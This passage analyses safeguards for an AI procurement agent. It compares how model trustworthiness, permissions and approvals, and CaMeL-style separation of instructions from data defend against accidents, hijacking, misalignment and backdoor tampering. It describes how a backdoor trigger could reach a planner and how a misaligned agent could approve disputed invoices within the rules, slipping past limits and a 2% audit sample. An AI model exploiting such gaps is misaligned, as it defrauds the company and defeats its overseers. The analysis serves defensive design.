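| Failure | A more trustworthy model | Permissions, limits, approvals and backups | Separating instructions from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Makes fewer mistakes, including ones nobody foresaw | Limit the loss and undo some of it, but allow wrong payments that follow the rules | Helps a little, because the agent can't improvise beyond its plan |
| Hijack | Resists more attacks, but not all | Limit what a hijacked agent can do | Blocks planted instructions, but false data can still get through |
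| Misalignment | Deals with the cause, but is hard to verify | Contain the agent unless it finds a gap or does harm within the rules | Helps little, because the planning model still chooses the actions |
| Tampering | Helps only if the company can trust where the model came from | Limit the damage without anyone having to find the backdoor | Helps if the trigger arrives in untrusted text |

Only permissions and similar safeguards offer substantial protection against all four. They don't depend on knowing what went wrong, which is especially useful against a backdoor that ordinary tests would miss.

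Foerster and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter CaMeL's planning model. If someone did put a backdoor in it, a trigger phrase in an invoice wouldn't activate the backdoor, because the planner never reads invoices. The phrase could reach the quarantined model, but the worst that model could do is return false values. A trigger such as the date could still activate the planner's backdoor, and the planner could then write a harmful plan.

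The safeguards are weakest when harm looks like normal work. Suppose the procurement agent approves disputed invoices to clear a backlog. The suppliers are genuine, the accounts are on file and the amounts are within the contracts. Spending limits wouldn't stop these payments, and none of them would need a clerk's approval. CaMeL wouldn't help either, since no outsider planted an instruction.

The company could have a clerk check a random 2% of payments afterwards. If the agent wrongly approved 50 disputed invoices in a month, the clerk would have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of them. If it approved only one, the clerk would miss it 98% of the time.
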